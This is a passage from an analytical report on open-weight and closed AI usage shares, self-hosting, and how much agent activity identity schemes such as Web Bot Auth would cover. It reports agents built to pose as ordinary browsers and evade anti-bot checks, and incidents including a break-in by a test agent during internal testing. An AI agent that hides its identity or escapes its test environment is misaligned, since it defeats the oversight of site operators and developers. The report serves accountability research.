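August is clearer evidence of what Fable 5's users do when they leave by choice. Anthropic had released Opus 5 at roughly half the price, and nine in ten teams using Fable 5 cut back. More of them switched to Opus 5 than to other models, and Fable 5's share of spending fell from 13.2% to 4.9%. The two episodes suggest that people who use the most expensive closed models mostly move to other closed models, at least at first. But the suspension lasted only eighteen days and affected a model that few had built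 anything on, so it is weak evidence of how customers would respond to losing a model they had relied on for a year.

The gateways could settle the question for June by comparing teams that used Fable 5 before 12 June with similar teams that had never tried it, to see how each group's use of open models changed after that date.

### Whether self-hosting itself is rising

No data show self-hosted use growing as a share of all use. World token use has been growing about tenfold a year, so self-hosted use would have to grow that fast just to keep its share.

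The closest thing to a measured trend is the growth in GGUF repositories described earlier. If that pace lasted a year, the number of repositories would grow nearly twentyfold, faster than token use, but a count of uploaded files doesn't measure how much anyone runs them.

Stripe is a better-documented case. Mozilla reports that Stripe serves open models with vLLM, handles 50 million calls a day and has cut its inference costs by 73%. At 1,000 tokens a call, that would be 50 billion tokens a day, slightly more than AT&T's entire use. But Stripe now does this work on a third of the GPUs it used before, which suggests that it was already running models on its own machines and made them more efficient. Its case is therefore stronger evidence that self-hosting can be large than that it is growing.

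Self-hosted use has very probably risen in absolute terms, since better models now fit on the same machines and almost every other kind of use has grown. Whether it has kept up with hosted use is unknown.

### Indicators and forecasts

Someone tracking the shift each month could record the following.

| Indicator | Latest reading | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight odds in tokens and in spending, within one edition of a report | Vercel, September 2026: about 2.4 and 0.3 | The speed of the shift |
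| The same odds without the largest developer | Vercel, July 2026, without DeepSeek: about 0.17 | A shift that depends on one company |
| Closed models' total tokens | OpenRouter, week of 20 July 2026, four developers: 13.2 trillion | Falling use, as opposed to a falling share |
| Change in price per token, average and median team | Vercel, August 2026: −23.2% and −7.6% | A shift that depends on a few customers |
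| Time between an open model's launch and the release of its weights | Kimi K3: weights scheduled but not released at launch | Developers withholding weights |
| Companies that state where their open models run | Stripe | Growth in self-hosting |

Shares of requests have become a poor indicator of this shift. Clubic reports that nearly a third of the requests on Vercel's gateway now go to decision models, which choose from a fixed set of answers and write no text.

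Data on company spending would cover the direct contracts that gateways miss. Ramp, which handles payments for businesses, publishes a monthly index of what its customers spend on AI. Econ Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, a newsletter built on this data, reports that 1% of firms account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Those firms spent $9,568 per employee in September, 3.1% less than in July, although token volumes rose. The newsletter attributes the drop mainly to falling prices for frontier models. A move to self-hosting would look much the same in this data, so the index alone can't show whether firms are making one.

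Dated forecasts are rare. AT&T has a company target of going from about 40% to 70% open models by around September 2027. That would be a 3.5-fold rise in the odds over a year, far slower than the rise on either gateway in 2026. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, called the August record "very likely just the start" but gave no figure or date. Vercel's July report predicted that an open-weight developer would "soon" be second by volume on its gateway, and DeepSeek reached second place that month.

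If the trend is extended from September, open models' share on Vercel in December 2026 would be about 84% at OpenRouter's pace and 92% at Vercel's own pace from April to August. Neither projection is very reliable. In April, the same method applied to the previous four months would have predicted 23% for August, but the actual share was 56%. Typical models now peak within a month of launch, so one good, cheap closed model could also push the share back down before the end of the year.

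## Calculating how much activity an identity tier limited to hosted services covers

An identifier scheme covers an agent's action if the action carries an identifier that someone else can check. Coverage therefore depends on how much activity happens in each place where a model can run, and on how much of the activity there carries identifiers. With the five places numbered 1 to 5 (developers' services, inference hosts, rented machines, operators' own machines and AI companies' internal use):

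coverage = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄ + w₅f₅

Each w is a place's share of all agent activity, and the five shares add up to 1. Each f is the fraction of that place's activity that carries an identifier. Both must use the same unit. If w is a share of tokens, f must be a fraction of tokens too, because a thousand signed page requests may take fewer tokens than one unsigned coding session.

### A simple case

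Suppose the frontier developers identify everything that agents do on their services, nobody else identifies anything, and the total leaves out AI companies' internal use. If self-hosted agents account for a fraction u of all activity, and closed models have a share c of the hosted remainder, the formula reduces to:

coverage = (1 − u) × c

Coverage falls below half once u, the self-hosted share of activity, exceeds 1 − 1/(2c). In the April week for which Borri and colleagues report the split on OpenRouter, c was 51.6% by tokens and 84.7% by spending. At those values, coverage falls below half once self-hosting exceeds about 3% of activity measured by tokens, or about 41% measured by spending.

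| Closed share on OpenRouter (c) | Coverage if u = 5% | Coverage if u = 11% | Value of u at which coverage is half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, late 2025: about 67% | 63% | 59% | 25% |
| Tokens, mid-April 2026: 51.6% | 49% | 46% | 3% |
| Tokens, summer 2026: 27.1% | 26% | 24% | Below half even at zero |
| Spending, mid-April 2026: 84.7% | 80% | 75% | 41% |
| Spending, summer 2026: 74.4% | 71% | 66% | 33% |

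The first row uses the estimate by Aubakirova and colleagues that open models had about a third of tokens by late 2025. The 3% threshold is so low only because the closed share that week was barely above half. The closed share has risen and fallen a lot. In the first week of 2024, when OpenRouter was tiny, closed models had 15.6% of its tokens, so a scheme run by their developers would have covered no more than that.

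The spending rows also depend on an assumed price for self-hosted tokens. At the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid for open-weight models in April, self-hosters would have to process about 69% of all tokens to account for 41% of spending. At the average closed-model price, 30% of tokens would be enough. The open-weight price is the more natural choice, but a company that moved work from Claude to its own servers might reasonably value that work at the price it used to pay.

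### The same calculation for all agents outside China

OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, so the ranges from earlier sections are a better basis for this calculation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI process an estimated 42 to 201 trillion agentic tokens a day for their customers, and self-hosters 1 to 10 trillion. Scaling up from OpenRouter gave 20 to 68 trillion a day for hosted open-weight models, but the traffic that Fireworks and Together AI claim suggests the total is at least 39 trillion.

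That higher minimum lowers the bottom of the earlier working estimate that closed models have two-thirds to three-quarters of hosted agentic tokens. If closed and open use are both at the bottom of their ranges, the closed share is now 52% instead of 67%. If both are at the top, it is still 75%. A fairer estimate is half to three-quarters, provided the two hosts' claims are accurate and their customers use agents about as much as OpenRouter's do.

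The table below combines these ranges. The low case uses the lowest estimate of closed use and the highest estimates of everything else, and the high case does the reverse. The middle case uses the geometric mean of each range, which suits ranges whose high end is several times the low end. All three cases still assume that participating companies identify everything on their services.

| | Low | Middle | High |
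|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-weight tokens a day (trillions) | 42 | 92 | 201 |
| Hosted open-weight tokens a day (trillions) | 68 | 51 | 39 |
| Self-hosted tokens a day (trillions) | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| **Coverage by tokens** | | | |
| Frontier developers only | 35% | 63% | 83% |
| Inference hosts added | 92% | 98% | over 99% |
| Companies renting out AI chips added, at most | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Coverage by spending** | | | |
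| Frontier developers only | 81% | 93% | 98% |
| Inference hosts added | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |

In the spending rows, a closed-weight token costs eight times as much as an open-weight one, which was the ratio on OpenRouter over the summer, and a self-hosted token costs the open-weight price.

Self-hosted use is the least certain of the three quantities, but it affects coverage the least. Increasing it from 1 trillion to 10 trillion tokens lowers developers-only coverage by about five percentage points at most. Increasing closed-model use from the bottom of its range to the top, with the other two quantities at their middle values, raises that coverage from 44% to 79%. Token counts from Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore improve the coverage estimate more than a perfect survey of self-hosters would.

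Several things that the table leaves out could change the result.

- **China.** Adding 28 trillion agentic tokens a day for mainland China lowers developers-only coverage in the middle case from 63% to 53%.
- **Internal use.** AI companies don't publish how much they use their own agents. If internal use were a fifth of all activity, the middle figure would be 50% if the companies left their own agents unlabelled and 70% if they labelled all of them.
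- **Capability.** Most personal computers can't run a model that finishes four-hour tasks, but excluding all of them would still leave company servers with roughly 0.9 to 9 trillion self-hosted tokens a day. A capability filter would also remove many cheap hosted models, both open and closed, and the public data don't show how many agentic tokens each of those processed.

### Which members matter most

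Measured by tokens, coverage rises most from adding inference hosts, by 35 percentage points in the middle case and 57 in the low one. Adding the companies that rent out AI chips raises it by at most 2 points in the middle case and 8 in the low one. Reaching even those figures would require every self-hoster to rent its machines and the rental companies to get all of them to attach identifiers. Measured by spending, coverage hardly depends on which companies join, because the three frontier developers already account for more than four-fifths of the total in every case.

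But the inference hosts' contribution is also the easiest to lose, because their customers can take the same open weights elsewhere. Many customers are used to switching. Borri and colleagues find that 70% of OpenRouter accounts have used at least two providers.

If half of the hosted open-weight activity moved to self-hosting after the hosts joined, self-hosted agents' share of activity in the middle case would rise from 2% to about 20%, and coverage would fall from 98% to about 80%. If two-thirds of the self-hosted activity ran on rented machines, including the rental companies could recover up to 13 points of coverage. Their membership adds little while few people self-host, but it would matter a good deal if the scheme itself led people to self-host.

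Some customers of closed models might leave too, but they would have to give up the model as well as the host. So the developers-only figure is probably the more stable of the two, at least for work that open models can't yet do.

### Why a hosted model doesn't guarantee an identified action

The calculation so far sets f at 1 for every participating company, but in practice f is much lower. With agent programs such as Claude Code, requests to a bank or website often come from the user's own laptop, so they arrive from an ordinary home internet address.

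Some agent products are designed to look like ordinary web users. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, 6 present themselves as the Chrome browser and connect from local or residential addresses. Only 7 publish a stable name and a list of internet addresses by which a website could recognise them. One company, Browser Use, advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". *FP-Agent* (2026), a paper on recognising browsing agents by the technical traces they leave, concludes that voluntary identification doesn't work when agents choose not to identify themselves.

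To cover half of all tokens in the middle case, the three frontier developers would need identifiers on 79% of the activity on their services. If the inference hosts also took part, the average across developers and hosts would need to be 51%. The developers could probably reach the required level for agents whose programs also run on the developers' machines. For other agents, they would have to persuade users to leave the identifier in place.

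The company that attaches an identifier may also have no role in building or running the model. *The age of agents*, from Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, describes "signed agents" that act for end users and not for a single company. They often work through a remote browser rented from a company such as Browserbase or Anchor Browser, and that company signs the requests. A self-hosted open model that controls a remote browser could therefore send signed requests, while Claude controlling a browser on someone's laptop might send unsigned ones.

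So f can be above zero for self-hosted models. A tier of browser companies and a tier of model companies would cover sets of agents that overlap only partly.

### Web Bot Auth

The most developed scheme in use is Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), older methods fail because any program can copy the line of text that bots normally use to identify themselves, and lists of trusted internet addresses soon go out of date.

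Under Web Bot Auth, the operator of a bot or agent holds a private cryptographic key and publishes the matching public key on its domain. Its software signs each request with the private key and includes a pointer to the public key. The website, or a security company that handles its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature.

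A signature has to cover at least the domain of the website it is meant for, and the draft standard recommends that it expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for reused signatures. Covering the specific page is optional, so someone who intercepted a signature that covered only the domain could use it for other pages on that site until it expired. An operator whose key is stolen can only remove it from the published list, and each verifier keeps accepting the key until it refreshes its copy of the list.

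The standard isn't final. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google wrote the current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, adopted it on 1 September 2026, after companies had been using the protocol for more than a year.

#### Who signs and who checks

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs its browser traffic with one key for the whole service, though Amazon plans to give customers their own keys. Google signs only a subset of the requests from its Google-Agent, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Web Bot Auth* (2026) quotes Google as saying it is testing the protocol with some agents hosted on its own infrastructure.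 Google also advises websites to keep checking addresses and to use signatures as a supplement.

Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* describes a similar service that lets a website allow, delay, challenge or block the traffic it has verified. Visa and Mastercard have built their agent payment schemes on the same foundation. All the signers named here run the agent's browser or program on machines they control, which fits the idea that where the request comes from matters more than where the model runs.

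#### What a signature identifies

A Web Bot Auth signature identifies the service that sent a request. If all of a service's customers share one key, the signature can't identify a particular instance, which Chan and colleagues require of an ID. How much activity the tier covers therefore depends on how specific an identifier must be. An action by ChatGPT agent counts as identified if a website operator only needs to know that it came from OpenAI's service, but not if the operator needs to know which session it came from.

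Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells Cloudflare's example of Ezra, an assistant who runs errands for four clients. If a bank notices one client trying to guess passwords through Ezra, it can only ban Ezra, which shuts out the other three clients. Websites have the same problem with a popular agent. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) attributes this problem to intermediaries that hide the user from the website.

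To deal with this, Cloudflare and the identity company Tools for Humanity proposed Trusted Agent Delegation on 5 November 2026, a framework that would offer graduated levels of user identification. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes one element, a hashed user ID. This is a scrambled code that stands for one account without revealing whose it is, so a website can act against that account alone. A coalition plans to take the work to the Internet Engineering Task Force but hadn't named its members by 8 November.

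An identifier also doesn't guarantee that an agent will behave well, according to Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026). In October, Cloudflare therefore began continuously checking whether the bots it had verified respect websites' rules, such as requests to slow down.

### How much agent traffic carries a signature

No public figure gives the signed share of agents' web requests. The published numbers that come closest measure something else:

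| Figure | What it counts | Why it isn't the signed share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 30 agents signed its requests | Products in Staufer and colleagues' survey | Ignores how much each product does, and others have started signing since |
| Over 800 entries | Known bots and agents in Cloudflare's directory | Counts operators, many of them crawlers, and not requests |
| 60.6% of requests for web pages | All bots on Cloudflare's network, week to 10 August 2026 | Includes search crawlers and scanners |
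| About 69% of AI-driven traffic | OpenAI's bots, as observed by the vendor Decodo | Includes training crawlers, signed or not |

Search Engine Journal calls the 60.6% it reports an outer bound on agent traffic. Agents may be a small part of it. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* describes AI companies crawling the web at unprecedented scale, and a crawler that collects training data isn't an agent doing a task. Cloudflare's directory is growing by around 50 applications a week, which shows that more operators want recognition but doesn't show how much of their traffic they sign.

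Request counts can also misrepresent how much work agents do. PPC Land, reporting Decodo's analysis, contrasts a person who opens three or four pages to research a camera with an agent that may send thousands of requests for the same task. A single signed shopping agent could therefore greatly raise the signed share of requests while doing little of the total agent work. Request counts may instead miss most of the work of coding agents, which use enormous numbers of tokens but mostly read and edit files and may hardly contact a website.

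Cloudflare and Akamai could publish the number of requests with valid signatures now. The total number of agent requests is much harder to obtain, because an agent that imitates Chrome from a home IP address is counted as a human visitor. Fingerprinting techniques such as those in *FP-Agent* could provide an estimate from a sample of websites, but they would still miss agents designed to escape detection.

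Until someone does this, f is a guess. If a tenth of the activity on the three developers' services carried an identifier that outsiders could check, coverage in the middle case would be about 6%, compared with 63% if all of it did. Coverage in late 2026 seems likely to be nearer 6% than 63%, because Google signs only some requests, one of the 30 agents in the survey signed its requests, and many coding agents run on users' own machines.

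### Where the model ran in known incidents

Known incidents are a rough check on whether most harm occurs in the same places as most activity. The table sorts six prominent cases from 2025 and 2026 only by where the model ran.

| Incident | Disclosed | Where the model ran |
|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG, malware used against Ukrainian authorities | July 2025 | An inference host, serving an open-weight Qwen model |
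| Data extortion against at least 17 organisations | August 2025 | Developer's service (Anthropic) |
| PromptLock, a ransomware prototype | August 2025 | Designed for a self-hosted open-weight model from OpenAI |
| Espionage campaign against about 30 organisations | November 2025 | Developer's service (Anthropic) |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 2026 | Internal testing (OpenAI) |
| Breaches of three organisations | July 2026 | Testing (Anthropic) |

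Anthropic disclosed both cases involving its customers. Ukraine's computer emergency team reported LAMEHUG, and the security company ESET found PromptLock, which turned out to be the work of New York University researchers, not criminals. METR's August 2026 investigation covers the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure about its tests. LAMEHUG and PromptLock are programs that get instructions from a model, so they are agents only in a loose sense.

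A scheme limited to the frontier developers' customers would have covered the model's host in two of the six cases. Extending it to the developers' own tests would raise that to four, and adding inference hosts would raise it to five. The sixth case, PromptLock, is the only self-hosted one, and nobody is known to have used it in an attack.

An identity tier that includes the host may still not identify an agent's actions. Both groups of attackers on Anthropic's service used Claude Code, which normally sends its commands from the user's machine, so the victims would probably have seen no identifier even if Anthropic had issued one. Anthropic could connect the activity to accounts because it could see the prompts, which doesn't require an identifier on outgoing requests.

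The testing cases have a different gap, because a company that believes its test agents can't reach the internet has little reason to give them identifiers for use there. A scheme that exempted agents in closed test environments would exempt the ones whose escape would be a surprise. Labelling them anyway would take the companies little effort, since they control both the model and the program.

### Why the known cases overrepresent hosted models

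Six cases are too few to estimate a share from, and cases involving hosted models are more likely to come to light. The developer of a hosted model can read its customers' prompts, employs people to look for misuse and publishes some of what it finds. When an attacker self-hosts, no outside company sees the prompts. The victim may find the damage and even suspect an AI agent, but it usually can't tell which model was involved or where it ran. PromptLock is known because someone found the program itself, which contained the name of its model.

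If investigators identify and publish a hosted case with probability a and a self-hosted one with probability b, the known cases overstate the ratio of hosted to self-hosted cases by a factor of a ÷ b. For example, if the public record contains five hosted cases for every self-hosted one, but a hosted case is ten times as likely to appear there, then self-hosted cases actually outnumber hosted ones by two to one. Nobody knows the value of a ÷ b, but it is very likely above 1.

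There are reasons to think much serious misuse really did involve hosted models. Closed models have been better at long tasks, most people find it easier to subscribe to a service than to run a server, and an attacker with stolen account details doesn't pay for the usage. Developers also have reasons to keep some incidents quiet, especially those caused by their own tests, which would make hosted cases less visible than assumed in the correction.

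### Coverage of activity and coverage of harm

Even an accurate figure for activity wouldn't give the share of harmful activity that a scheme covers, because people who intend harm can choose where to run their models. Suppose that coverage of activity is C and that a token outside the scheme is k times as likely to contribute to harm as one inside it. Coverage of harm is then:

C ÷ (C + k × (1 − C))

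| Coverage of activity | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 20 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% (frontier developers only) | 63% | 25% | 8% | 3% |
| 98% (inference hosts added) | 98% | 91% | 71% | 49% |

If the inference hosts take part, attackers outside the scheme would have to be about 50 times as harmful per token before the scheme missed half of the harm. A small group that deliberately avoids identifiers could easily reach that level when the other self-hosters are mostly banks, hospitals and hobbyists, whose agents do no harm. Introducing a scheme would also raise k over time, since it gives attackers a new reason to leave and honest users very little reason to.

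The capability results indicate that an attacker who leaves the hosted services has to use a weaker model or pay for a very large server. Either makes attacks that need hours of unattended work less likely to succeed. This disadvantage is shrinking as open models improve, and it never applied to simple frauds, which small models can already carry out.
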